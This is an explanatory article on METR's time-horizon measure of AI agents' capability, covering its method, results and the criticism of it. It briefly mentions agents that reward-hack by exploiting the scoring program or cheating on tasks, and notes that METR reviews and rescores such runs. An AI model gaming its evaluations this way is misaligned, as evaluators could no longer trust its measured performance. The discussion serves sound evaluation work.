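# Is the task time horizon a valid measure of AI agents' capability?

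## How METR calculates a time horizon

A task time horizon expresses an AI agent's capability as a length of human work. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands on a computer and work through a job in many steps. An agent with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025 in the paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. When METR plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates, the points rise roughly exponentially. People now regularly cite this chart in forecasts of AI progress and arguments about policy, but researchers disagree about how well it supports them. Much of the disagreement is about particular steps in the calculation, such as whose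 working time METR records and which tasks it picks.

An ordinary benchmark score is the share of that benchmark's questions a model gets right, so there is no obvious way to compare 60% on one benchmark with 90% on another. Benchmarks also saturate, meaning that models come to solve nearly every question and the score can no longer separate a good model from a better one. To address these problems, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), a revised version of the March paper, uses human working time to place models from GPT-2, released in 2019, to the agents of 2025 on one scale. It traces the idea to the researcher Richard Ngo, who in 2023 suggested rating AI systems by the length of working time over which they outperform most human experts at most tasks.

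### The tasks

METR starts with a task suite, a fixed collection of tasks that range from trivial to very long. The original suite, TH1, has 170 tasks from three sources.

The shortest tasks are the 66 software atomic actions (SWAA), single-step questions that take a person between one and 30 seconds. In one, the test taker sees four file names and picks the file most likely to contain a password. METR wrote these questions to measure older models, which score almost nothing on longer tasks. It drafted 71 questions before running any model on them, then dropped the five that more than one human tester had failed.

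Most of the suite's tasks (97) come from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), which covers software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. HCAST tasks take people from one minute to 30 hours. A typical task, which takes 56 minutes, is to write a script that converts data files from one format to another, working out the conversion rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to write custom graphics processor code for a program that tests trading strategies, aiming to make it 30 times faster.

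The remaining seven tasks are from RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning research engineering. METR counts all of them as eight hours long. In one, the test taker gets a script that fine-tunes a language model and has to make the script run as fast as possible without changing its behaviour.

A program scores every task in the suite, so every task needs a result that a program can check. The tasks are also self-contained, so nobody needs to know a company's history or ask a colleague anything to complete them. The instructions run from a sentence or two to a few paragraphs, sometimes with code or data attached. METR keeps most of the tasks private so that they don't end up in models' training data.

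The suite has changed twice since. In January 2026 METR (2026) released TH1.1, which has 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks from HCAST, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors, or an agent could easily cheat. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which matters for strong agents because they still fail those tasks. TH2 followed in November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), TH2 added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended tasks.

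### The human times

Each task then needs a human time, so METR pays people, called baseliners, to attempt tasks and records how long they take. Baseliners are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and they earn bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than other baseliners. METR records their screens to prevent cheating. For TH1, Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours.

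The human time of a task is the geometric mean of the completion times from people's successful attempts. If two people take 30 minutes and two hours, the geometric mean is 60 minutes (the square root of 30 times 120), while the ordinary average is 75. One very slow person raises the geometric mean less than the ordinary average. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because completion times vary more by ratios than by differences, and because it predicted the agents' success better than the ordinary average did.

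Some tasks don't fit this procedure. The usual timing setup adds seconds or tens of seconds of overhead, which is too much for a question that takes two seconds, so METR employees answered the SWAA questions in a web app built for them. On RE-Bench, the baseliners had eight hours to get the best score they could. The researchers estimated the times for 21 HCAST tasks themselves. All of these times have some error, and they exclude failed attempts.

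### The agents' runs

METR runs each agent on each task several times, because the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Kwa and colleagues made about eight runs per task. METR now makes six, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its web page for new horizons. The model works inside a scaffold, a program that passes its commands to the machine and returns the output. The model continues until it submits an answer or uses up its budget.

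METR counts every run as a success or a failure. Many tasks are already pass-or-fail. For an HCAST task with a graded score, the agent has to reach the same target the baseliners were trying to reach, and for RE-Bench it has to match the average score of people who worked between seven and nine hours. This method gives no partial credit. When Kwa and colleagues kept the graded scores, the horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly two hours, roughly double the usual figure. They thought that overstated the model's ability, since averaging half marks on a task is easier than matching a person half the time.

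Reviewers also check runs that look like reward hacking, where an agent gets a passing score by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the task. They rescore them where necessary.

### The success curve

METR now has, for each agent, a pile of successes and failures on tasks of known human time. Long tasks fail more often than short ones, and METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line, to describe how the chance of success falls. In symbols:

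logit(p) = β(log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task, and t is the time the task takes a human. The logit of p is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which is zero when success and failure are equally likely. METR fits the other two numbers, h and β, so that the curve matches the agent's record as closely as possible.

When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%. So h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β describes how quickly success falls off: each doubling of human time lowers the logit by β. (The choice of base 2 for the logarithm only affects the size of β. The horizon is the same in any base.)

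For an agent with h = 60 minutes and β = 0.6, a 15-minute task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the logit is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and the success rate is about 77%. A four-hour task is two doublings longer, so the logit is −1.2 and the success rate is about 23%. The success rate declines gradually as tasks get longer, so this agent can still complete some tasks several times longer than its horizon and fail some that are much shorter.

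The same curve gives the 80% time horizon, so METR needs no extra runs to calculate it. The logit of 80% is ln 4, or about 1.39. Dividing that by the slope, 0.6, gives 2.3 doublings, and an hour halved 2.3 times is about 12 minutes. So the agent with a one-hour horizon at 50% has a 12-minute horizon at 80%.

A slope of 0.6 is realistic because Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which implies slopes between about 0.5 and 0.7. Some agents have flatter curves. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes for that model. The 80% horizon is almost eleven times shorter, which implies a slope of about 0.4.

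Many HCAST tasks belong to families of similar tasks, such as building crosswords of different sizes, and an agent that can do one can often do the rest. When fitting the curve, METR weights each task in a family of n by 1/√n, so a family of four counts as two tasks rather than four.

METR's formula closely resembles those of item-response theory, the statistics behind many standardized exams, in which analysts estimate the test takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together from the results. METR instead fixes each task's difficulty in advance, as the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it, and estimates only the values that describe the agent. This lets METR express the result in minutes and hours. It also assumes that going from three minutes to 30 is as big a step for an AI as going from 30 minutes to five hours, an assumption that Fithian (2026) set out to relax in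 *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

### The confidence interval

METR publishes a 95% confidence interval with its horizons and calculates it by resampling. It draws task families at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats, so some families appear more than once and others are left out. It draws tasks within those families, and runs within those tasks, in the same way. It then fits the curve again and records the horizon. METR repeats this process 10,000 times, and the interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the resulting horizons.

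The interval shows how far the horizon might have moved if METR had collected a different set of tasks of the same general kind, not the range of task lengths the agent can handle. It also doesn't account for every source of error. The resampling treats each human time as exactly known, but ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, that allowing for uncertainty in those times widens the intervals by 14%.

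The intervals are wide, and for the strongest agents they extend much further above the estimate than below it. An agent that solves most of the long tasks has few failures from which to estimate where its curve crosses 50%, so a draw that omits some of those failures can give a much longer horizon. On TH1, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate. On TH1.1, which added more long tasks, it was 2.3 times. The interval was wide again for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its horizon as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally, because the suite has few very long tasks, many of those have guessed human times, and the best agents have nearly saturated the suite.

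The headline results look like this, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Agent | Suite | 50% time horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | TH1 (March 2025) | 56 minutes (28 to 94 minutes) | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | TH1.1 (January 2026) | 5 hours 20 minutes (2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes) | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | TH1.1 | about 12 hours (5.3 to 66 hours) | Cotra |
| Best public models, 20 November 2026 | TH2 | up to 27 hours | Kinniment and colleagues |

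The rows are not strictly comparable. Changing the task suite changes the time horizon measured for the same model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 56 minutes on TH1 to 60 on TH1.1, and OpenAI's GPT-5 went from 138 minutes to 214. The first two rows also predate 3 March 2026, when METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a term in the fit that discourages extreme values. The 27-hour figure applies to tasks with checkable answers.

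### From horizons to a doubling time

METR plots each model's 50% horizon against its release date. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so every doubling takes up the same height and steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. METR fits a straight line to the models that were at the frontier when they were released. The doubling time is the number of days it takes for the horizon to double along this line.

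Kwa and colleagues estimate that the time horizon doubled every 207 days from 2019 to 2025, with an uncertainty interval of 166 to 240 days. As a rough check, the two ends of their chart are GPT-2, with a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, in April 2025, with one of about 110 minutes. That is a 3,300-fold increase, or nearly 12 doublings in a little over six years, so each doubling took somewhat more than six months. METR's estimates of the doubling time for recent models alone are shorter.

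The early part of the line is based on little evidence. GPT-2 could not run in the scaffold, so the researchers gave it zero on every HCAST and RE-Bench task, reasoning reasonably that the much stronger GPT-3 also scores zero on them. GPT-2's position on the chart depends entirely on one-step questions about things like file names.

Still, Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of the line more than any single point on it. All the agents face the same tasks, so if METR picked tasks that are unusually easy for AI, every horizon would be too long by a similar factor. The line would shift upward without getting steeper, and the doubling time would stay the same. This argument assumes that the error is about the same for weak agents as for strong ones, which can't be checked from the line itself.

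### Common misreadings

A time horizon measures the length of tasks by how long they take a person. An agent with a two-hour horizon does not necessarily work for two hours, and the figure is not a limit on how long it can run unattended. METR reports that on the tasks agents complete, they are typically several times faster than people, partly because they often write in one go what a programmer would build up by trial and error. Kwa and colleagues count a month as about 167 working hours, and by that convention 27 hours is more than three full working days.

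An agent can complete some tasks longer than its time horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of about an hour, completed some tasks that take people more than four hours. Even so, people often describe the horizon as the longest task an agent can complete. *METR Time Horizons*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes it this way just above a correct account of the fitted curve.

Much of the variation behind a 50% success rate is between tasks, rather than between runs of the same task. METR looked at how GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 solved about a third of them every time, about a third never, and the rest on some runs but not others.

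Finally, METR does not count repetition towards a task's length. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one and finish in an hour. The long tasks METR has in mind are more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

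## The case that the trend is sound even where single figures are rough

METR's researchers treat the time horizon of any one model as a rough estimate. Thomas Kwa, who co-led the original paper, set out the measure's limitations in a note that METR (2026) published in January. METR had estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, and Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. He also sees little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. He thinks the most important results were the long-run doubling time of six to seven months and the date when horizons would reach one month of working time if that trend continued unchanged, which he gives as 2030.

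### One scale for models that share no test

In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a September 2025 podcast interview, David Rein, another of the paper's authors, explained why METR wanted such a scale. Without a common scale, anyone comparing a 2017 model with a 2025 model had to judge how much harder the later benchmark was, and people made different assumptions about that.

On METR's SWAA questions, which take people seconds, Kwa and colleagues report average scores of 40% for GPT-2, 65% for GPT-3 and 95% for GPT-3.5. Every model they list from GPT-4 on scores at least 97%, so these questions can't separate the later models. The HCAST tasks are too hard to separate the early ones. GPT-3 scored zero on them and GPT-3.5 scored 1%, while the first GPT-4 scored 23% and o3 scored 65%. Neither set is enough to compare GPT-2 with o3, but METR has human times for both, so it can place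 all of these models on one axis.

Few tasks fall between the two sets in length, though. Most SWAA questions take between two and 15 seconds, and most HCAST tasks take more than four minutes. GPT-3.5 solves nearly all the tasks below this gap and almost none above it, so METR has few tasks near the model's horizon from which to estimate it.

Kwa accepts that the SWAA questions are of lower quality than some easy benchmarks outside software. He argues that this hardly matters, because the slope is similar whether GPT-2's horizon is half a second or three seconds. A slope calculated from GPT-2 and o3 alone would differ by about a fifth, since the horizon would have doubled 13.7 times in the first case and 11.1 times in the second. The actual slope changes less than that, because it is fitted to a dozen models.

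### Errors in the level and errors in the slope

Suppose every human time METR recorded is three times too long, so a one-hour task counts as three hours. The agents still succeed and fail on the same tasks, so the success curve keeps its shape but shifts toward longer times, and every horizon triples. Two models with true horizons of one hour and four hours get horizons of three hours and 12 hours. The second is still four times the first, which is two doublings.

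In symbols, if each recorded time is c × t instead of t, each fitted horizon is c × h instead of h, and

log₂(c × h) = log₂ c + log₂ h

The extra term, log₂ c, is the same for every model. It moves the whole line up or down on METR's logarithmic chart without changing its slope, so the doubling time stays the same.

Some of the disputed choices affect the human completion times METR uses. Kwa says that using the ordinary average of baseliners' times instead of the geometric mean would raise the averages by about 25%, and that top engineers would be faster than METR's baseliners. He thinks it matters most that METR applies one convention consistently.

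Luck in the choice of tasks also tends to shift models' horizons in the same direction, because models mostly find the same tasks hard. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between models' results. This is why they could estimate the doubling time to within about 19%, even though the error bars on a single horizon were around a factor of two in each direction.

An error in a model's measured horizon also affects a forecast less than an error in the doubling time does. Kwa and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's o1, with a horizon of 39 minutes and a past doubling time of 218 days. A one-month horizon (167 working hours) is about eight doublings away, or 4.8 years. If o1's true horizon were half as long, the forecast date would be one doubling later, about 0.6 years. If the doubling time were twice as long, the date would be another 4.8 years later.

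An error that grows with task length does change the slope. Suppose METR's times are correct for the shortest tasks but increasingly too high for longer ones, reaching three times the true value for the longest. As models progress from the shortest tasks to the longest, METR would measure about 1.6 (log₂ 3) too many doublings.

The tasks span roughly a 10,000-fold range of human times, or 13.3 doublings. If METR overestimated the times for the longest tasks threefold, that would add 1.6 false doublings, or about 12%, and a true doubling time of 207 days would appear to be 185 days. If METR underestimated them threefold, it would appear to be about 235 days. Neither error would change the broad picture of progress since 2019. Kwa relies on this wide range when he argues that even timing errors related to task length wouldn't affect the doubling time much.

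### Why the recent trend is less secure

Kwa also reports an objection from Tom Cunningham, a colleague at METR. Most of the longer tasks have no timed human runs (on TH1.1, only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more do). If METR's researchers systematically overestimate or underestimate how long the untimed tasks take people, they could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025.

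The arithmetic supports Cunningham. Going from a one-hour horizon to a 12-hour horizon takes only 3.6 doublings. If METR overestimates the long end threefold, 1.6 of those doublings, or about 44%, are false.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released roughly a year apart, have measured horizons of about one hour and 12 hours. That is one doubling every 3.3 months or so, about twice the long-run rate. But if the true horizon of Opus 4.6 is four hours, the horizon doubled only twice that year, or once every six months, and most of the acceleration disappears.

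An error that large looks unlikely to come from random noise alone. In a March post on its modelling choices, METR (2026) estimated how removing the noise from the human times would change the horizons. The longest times in noisy data tend to be too high, so the times for the longest tasks are probably overestimates. The correction made little difference to 50% horizons before Opus 4.5, but it lowered the Opus 4.6 figure by 25 to 40%. With the standard model, the Opus 4.6 horizon fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, which still implies a doubling about every four months. METR could not rule out a 60% reduction, but even that would imply a doubling about every five months.

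This correction can't detect researchers who consistently guess too high, which is part of what worries Cunningham. The direction of the overall bias is also unclear. Kwa and colleagues suspected that their time estimates for long tasks were too low, because METR counts only successful attempts and people often fail at long tasks. That would make AI progress look slower than it is.

### The checks on the slope

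Kwa and colleagues multiplied every task's human time by a random factor, based on how much baseliners' times vary. They repeated this 10,000 times and recorded when each altered trend would reach a one-month horizon. They ran similar tests on the choice of tasks, runs, models and statistical settings. Overall, the middle 80% of the projected dates covered about two years, centred on mid-2029, and a doubling time much longer than eight months looked improbable.

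According to Kwa, the noise in human times had minimal impact. This is reassuring about random errors, which largely cancel out across 170 tasks, but it doesn't address Cunningham's objection, because an error shared by the long tasks would not cancel. A November 2026 reanalysis by ErnestScribbler moved doubling times by less than 10%, but it also didn't test whether stronger baseliners had worked on the harder tasks, which would be one such error.

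Kwa and colleagues also tried using only the fastest baseliner's time for each task, then only the slowest. They removed the RE-Bench tasks and changed the weights on task families. They describe the results as largely robust to these changes.

Extending the chart back to earlier models was a better test of the trend. Rein recalls that the first version, which Ben West made in December 2024, probably used only that year's models and showed a doubling time of four months. To see whether the trend went further back, the team then wrote the SWAA questions and tested GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

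The fit to models from 2023 to 2025, without SWAA, gives a doubling time of 172 days. The fit to all the tasks and all six years gives 207 days, and the difference is within the margin of error. Extending both rates back four years from the first GPT-4 to GPT-2 gives horizons that differ by less than a factor of three, which is close for a line based on about two years of models.

Kwa and colleagues also repeated the method on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark made from real issues in large open-source projects. Horizons again grew exponentially but doubled about every 70 days, compared with every 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. METR cited the faster rate in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, alongside trends fitted to parts of its own task suite.

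The mismatch probably arises because the error in the human times varies with task length. For SWE-bench Verified, annotators estimated in broad bands how long each task would take an engineer who already knows the code a little. Kwa and colleagues counted tasks in the shortest band, under 15 minutes, as 3.9 minutes each. METR's baseliners took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four of these tasks, a geometric mean of about 33. On two tasks in the band from one to four hours, they averaged 132 minutes, close to the assumed 120.

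The times for the easy SWE-bench Verified tasks are far too short for someone new to the code, while those for the harder tasks are about right. This shrinks the horizons of weak models most. Claude 3 Opus has a horizon of 50 seconds on SWE-bench Verified and 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks, while o1 has 51 minutes and 39 minutes. Between the two models, the horizon doubles nearly six times on SWE-bench Verified but only 2.6 times on METR's tasks. Six tasks are a small sample, but they suggest that the kind of error Cunningham describes can double an estimated rate of progress, though here the error affects the short tasks instead of the long ones.

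METR has since recalculated the trend, when it moved to TH1.1. On its page for new results, it also reports similar exponential trends outside software, at different absolute horizons. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies the idea to a separate benchmark, using language models' estimates of how long tasks take humans. The doubling times vary a good deal.

| Tasks | Models | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
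| TH1 | 2019 to 2025 | 207 days | Kwa and colleagues |
| HCAST and RE-Bench only | 2023 to 2025 | 172 days | Kwa and colleagues |
| SWE-bench Verified | late 2023 to 2024 | about 70 days | Kwa and colleagues |
| TH1.1 | since 2023 | 131 days | METR |
| TH1.1 | since 2024 | 89 days | METR |
| WeirdML | June 2023 to February 2026 | about 5 months | *WeirdML Time Horizons* |

The recent rates also depend more on the task suite than the long-run rate does. When METR switched from TH1 to TH1.1, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the one since 2024 fell from 109 to 89. The long-run figure stayed at 196 days, partly because METR reused the old results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

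On the forum LessWrong, the post *How to game the METR plot* pointed out how few of METR's tasks were between one and four hours long, the range where the time horizons of the best 2025 models fell. One commenter replied that the case for exponential progress also rests on the preceding six years and on replications in other datasets. That is a fair defence of exponential growth, but it is less help in choosing a doubling time, since the estimates in the table differ by almost a factor of three.

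### What Kwa and Rein concede

Kwa writes that his team did the minimum work needed for a sufficiently robust result because creating tasks and paying baseliners were expensive. The data are too thin for some secondary analyses, and he has grown more worried as models approach the top of the suite. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on TH1.1. By November, Kinniment and colleagues wrote in the title of their update that capabilities were "getting harder to measure".

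He also limits the claim to software and research tasks. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when models had to operate a computer by sight. Even within software, he doesn't think a two-hour horizon means people can hand a model any job shorter than two hours. Some work needs a success rate of 98% or more before it is worth automating.

Rein is also cautious about the recent trend. He says METR has fewer long tasks, and fewer timed runs on them, because the specialists they require cost more and fail more often. He had very low confidence in his best guess, which was that horizons had been doubling every four months since 2024 and that growth was still exponential. He called it "pretty sketchy" to fit separate lines to 10 or 15 points.

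But the long-run regularity changed Rein's mind. He had been extremely skeptical of plotting horizons against release dates, because he expected the labs' somewhat arbitrary decisions to hide any pattern. Kwa still holds that horizons spanning several orders of magnitude let METR infer how fast AI has been improving at software and research tasks, and the evidence supports that claim. Forecasts for the next few years need a more exact growth rate, because six further doublings would take two years at Rein's rate of one every four months and three and a half years at one every seven months.

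## The case that the chart cannot support the claims made from it

Kwa and Rein defend a narrow claim, about how fast AI has been improving at software and research tasks. People who cite the chart often want to say something much bigger, such as that AI will soon do whole jobs or run AI research without people. To get there from METR's data, a reader has to accept a chain of claims:

1. An agent succeeds half the time on METR's test tasks of a certain length.
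2. It would do about as well on software work of that length in general.
3. It is dependable enough to do that work without supervision.
4. It can therefore replace workers, or carry out AI research by itself.

A forecast also needs horizons to keep doubling.

Critics attack this chain of reasoning in two ways. Some argue that its starting point, METR's measurements, is too flawed to use. Others accept the measurements, at least for the sake of argument, but say that people read far too much into them. Nathan Witkin, an AI researcher, makes both arguments. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about language models, has lately concentrated on the second.

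### What people have used the chart to say

Whether people read too much into the chart depends on what they have said about it. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?*, a reprint of a New York Times article from April 2026, describes Wall Street investors studying the chart for signs that the AI boom is speeding up or fading. It also describes chief executives changing strategy because AI might one day replace whole departments. But it names no investor or executive who acted on the chart, so it is hard to tell how much the chart has affected investment.

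Forecasters' reliance on the chart is easier to document. Adam Scholl (2025), in *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, notes that METR's measure was the main input to the timeline forecast in AI 2027, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress by the AI Futures Project. According to Scholl, the scenario's audience included the US Vice President. This isn't evidence that the forecast changed any policy.

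In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox tells policymakers that if they have time to follow only one indicator, it should arguably be this one. Fox projects that if the trend continues, AI will complete month-long tasks in 2029 and year-long tasks in 2031. The explainer mentions the 50% success rate and the restriction to software. But its key message is that AI is getting exponentially better at solving complex software tasks "without human oversight", even though an agent that fails half the time needs a lot of oversight.

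Reporters make the same mistake. The New York Times article says METR found a doubling in the length of task that an agent could complete "reliably", but a 50% horizon is the length at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time. The article also introduces the measure as a way to find out how long agents can work before getting stuck. It does say plainly that the chart doesn't measure how many jobs AI can displace.

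In February 2026 MIT Technology Review called the chart "the most misunderstood graph in AI", as The Star notes. Sydney Von Arx, a member of METR's technical staff, told the magazine that people were "reading too much into the graph" in several ways. Thompson (2026), in *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood*, repeats her remark and blames the chart's popularity, arguing that once a chart becomes a meme, people give it meanings its makers never intended.

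### Witkin's case against the measurement

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph* (January 2026), thinks the argument fails at its first claim. If the human times are wrong, it is unclear what it means to say that an agent can do a one-hour task.

He argues that METR recruited baseliners largely through its staff's contacts, timed about three successful attempts per task, and paid people by the hour, which rewards slowness. He points out that the engineers who maintained METR's code were 5 to 18 times faster than baseliners on some of METR's own coding issues. He also estimates that about a third of the HCAST tasks in the original suite had public solutions, which models may have memorized.

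Errors in the human times would leave the doubling time unchanged if they shifted every horizon equally, but Witkin says they are probably uneven. A five-second task can't get much shorter however expert the person is, while a specialist might finish a "long" task in a fraction of the recorded time. Correcting the times would therefore shorten the long tasks more than the short ones, and progress would look slower.

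METR's confidence intervals don't resolve Witkin's objection, because METR fixed the human times before calculating the intervals. Witkin also says that nobody could calculate proper intervals for the human times, because the sample is biased and the same people timed several tasks. That claim is too strong, since analysts can estimate random variation from repeated attempts at the same task, as ErnestScribbler did. But they can't use those attempts to find out how a different group of engineers would have performed.

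Witkin's other points support only the claim that people read too much into the chart. He stresses that METR's tasks are unrealistic, citing differences from real work that Kwa and colleagues listed themselves. The agent doesn't compete or cooperate with other agents, a single mistake rarely has serious consequences, and the environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it. On the half of the tasks that METR rated messiest, meaning most like real work, no model in the original paper succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result.

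Even if he is right about that, METR could still have measured performance on tidy tasks accurately. The problem would be with the second claim, that agents do about as well on software work in general.

Witkin concludes that the graph "cannot be saved". Replying to readers on Transformer, which published the essay, he said that the graph should not change anyone's mind at all, except that people who doubted AI was improving at software engineering could safely drop that doubt. So he accepts the graph as evidence that AI is improving at software engineering, but not as evidence of how fast.

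### Marcus and Scholl on the later steps

Marcus used to attack the measurement too, arguing in *The latest AI scaling graph* in 2025 that the chart "hardly makes sense". A year later, METR's estimate of a horizon of around 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview caused alarm on social media. In response, Marcus assumed for the sake of argument in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that METR had made the graph carefully. He also called Mythos "awfully good at coding" compared with earlier models.

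Marcus mainly objects to inferring dependable autonomy from software ability. He considers reliability the key problem with generative AI, and a 50% success rate doesn't address it. When some commentators worried that Mythos had "broken" the graph by solving nearly all of METR's tasks, he replied that there was plenty of headroom left at 80% or 95% success.

He also argues that a 16-hour horizon on coding tasks is no evidence that Mythos can do most things a person can do in 16 hours. He suggests it might fail, for example, to watch a new two-hour film and discuss the plot sensibly. He expected Mythos to score under 20%, and perhaps under 10%, on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of paid online work. Epoch AI had earlier argued, similarly, that horizons vary by orders of magnitude between kinds of task, so it is unsurprising that many jobs shorter than an hour remain unautomated.

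Finally, Marcus doubts that the doubling will continue, arguing that a baby that doubles its weight in four months won't keep doing so until college. He suspects that many recent gains came from giving models tools such as code interpreters and verifiers, which work best in coding and maths and may help less elsewhere. This is a reasonable warning against extending the trend for decades, but he doesn't say by when it should slow. Six months later, Newsroom America reported that METR's update still found some capabilities improving exponentially.

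Scholl focuses on the last inference, to automated AI research and other world-changing abilities. METR can only use problems whose solutions a program can recognize, so somebody must already know what a solution looks like. Many important problems are hard because nobody knows yet what a solution would look like. Companies can also train models directly on problems with checkable answers, so models tend to be unusually good at them. Scholl compares forecasting transformative AI from such tasks to forecasting the moon landing from Stone Age canoeing records.

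The comparison to canoeing and spaceflight is a bit unfair, because software tasks are a real part of AI research. Fox gives this as a reason to watch the chart. But research also involves deciding which experiments are worth running, and a horizon measured on well-specified tasks leaves that out.

### METR's replies

METR did not comment to Transformer before it published Witkin's essay, but in a January note for METR, Kwa responds to several of the same criticisms, mainly by defending the slope. On its page of current horizons, METR concedes that its human times are probably too long for an expert. It suggests reading a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project.

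That answers part of Witkin's complaint about the maintainers, who had a big advantage because they knew their own code. But it doesn't help predict when an agent could replace them.

To check for the effect of memorized solutions, METR left out the public tasks and found in March 2026 that most models' 50% horizons changed by only 5 to 10%, though Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%.

METR largely agrees that people over-read the chart. It says an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs, because most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. Kwa adds that doubling the horizon doesn't double the degree of automation. An assistant with twice the horizon may need half as many interventions, but each takes longer because there is more code to understand and the failures are more complicated. One of the benchmark's makers, commenting under *How to game the METR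 plot*, wouldn't be surprised if doubling the horizon made work on very long tasks only about 1.2 times as fast.

But METR has also encouraged the broader readings. Its original announcement said that extrapolating the trend predicts that in under a decade agents will be able to "independently complete a large fraction of software tasks" that take people days or weeks. Witkin is right to object to how quickly this moves from a test suite to software work in general, and then to working independently.

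METR's leaders also connect the chart to automated AI research. In the April interview, its president, Chris Painter, said that 2026 was the first year in which full automation of AI research felt possible within the year. METR researchers gave odds of under 1% to around 10% that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build ever better AI systems, would begin in 2026. Those odds are low, but readers will naturally connect them to the chart because they come from the people who make it.

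### Could a worthless measure produce this line?

METR's numbers form a fairly straight line over six years, which would be odd if they were mostly noise. But the method may produce such a line automatically. *How to game the METR plot* raises this suspicion because it roughly recovered the exponential trend from each model's overall score, without looking at which tasks the model had solved.

A METR employee replied that the trend appears with other fitted curves as well. The cause, in this account, is that METR's tasks are spread roughly evenly over doublings of human time, while models' scores rise at a roughly steady rate. In a simplified version, the tasks cover D doublings, starting from a shortest task of length t₀, and an agent solves every task shorter than its horizon h and none that are longer. Its score s, the share of tasks it solves, is then

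s = (log₂ h − log₂ t₀) / D

or, rearranged,

log₂ h = log₂ t₀ + D × s

METR's tasks span about 13.3 doublings in length, so each extra 7.5 percentage points of score doubles the horizon. If scores rise by 7.5 points every seven months, the horizon doubles every seven months.

The exponential shape comes partly from how METR converts scores into hours, but the conversion can't make the scores rise. If AI companies had spent two years releasing models that solved no more tasks than earlier ones, the line would have been flat.

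The conversion also works only if human time has something to do with difficulty for AI. Suppose METR had assigned the times at random. Agents would then do about equally well on "short" and "long" tasks, the success curve would be nearly flat, and the point where it crosses 50% would jump around wildly or not exist. In fact, models' average success falls as human time rises. Another commenter on the same post calculated a rank correlation of −0.90 across all the tasks, and −0.71 without the questions that take people seconds. (A correlation of −1 would mean that every longer task was harder for the models.)

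That leaves errors with a pattern, such as the uneven overestimates that Witkin suspects. The largest gap he cites between baseliners and maintainers is a factor of 18. If the error grew smoothly from zero on the shortest tasks to that factor on the longest, about 4.2 of the 13.3 doublings would be false, and the doubling time would be about 300 days instead of 207. That is a serious correction, but growth would still be exponential.

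The error in METR's task times would have to be implausibly large to account for the whole exponential trend. If AI's real time horizon had grown by a fixed number of seconds each year, every doubling of METR's recorded time would have to add the same amount of real time. If METR's times are correct for tasks of two seconds (GPT-2's horizon) and four seconds, each doubling would add two seconds. o3's horizon of 110 minutes is nearly 12 doublings above GPT-2's, so tasks that METR records as taking people 110 minutes would really take them about 25 seconds.

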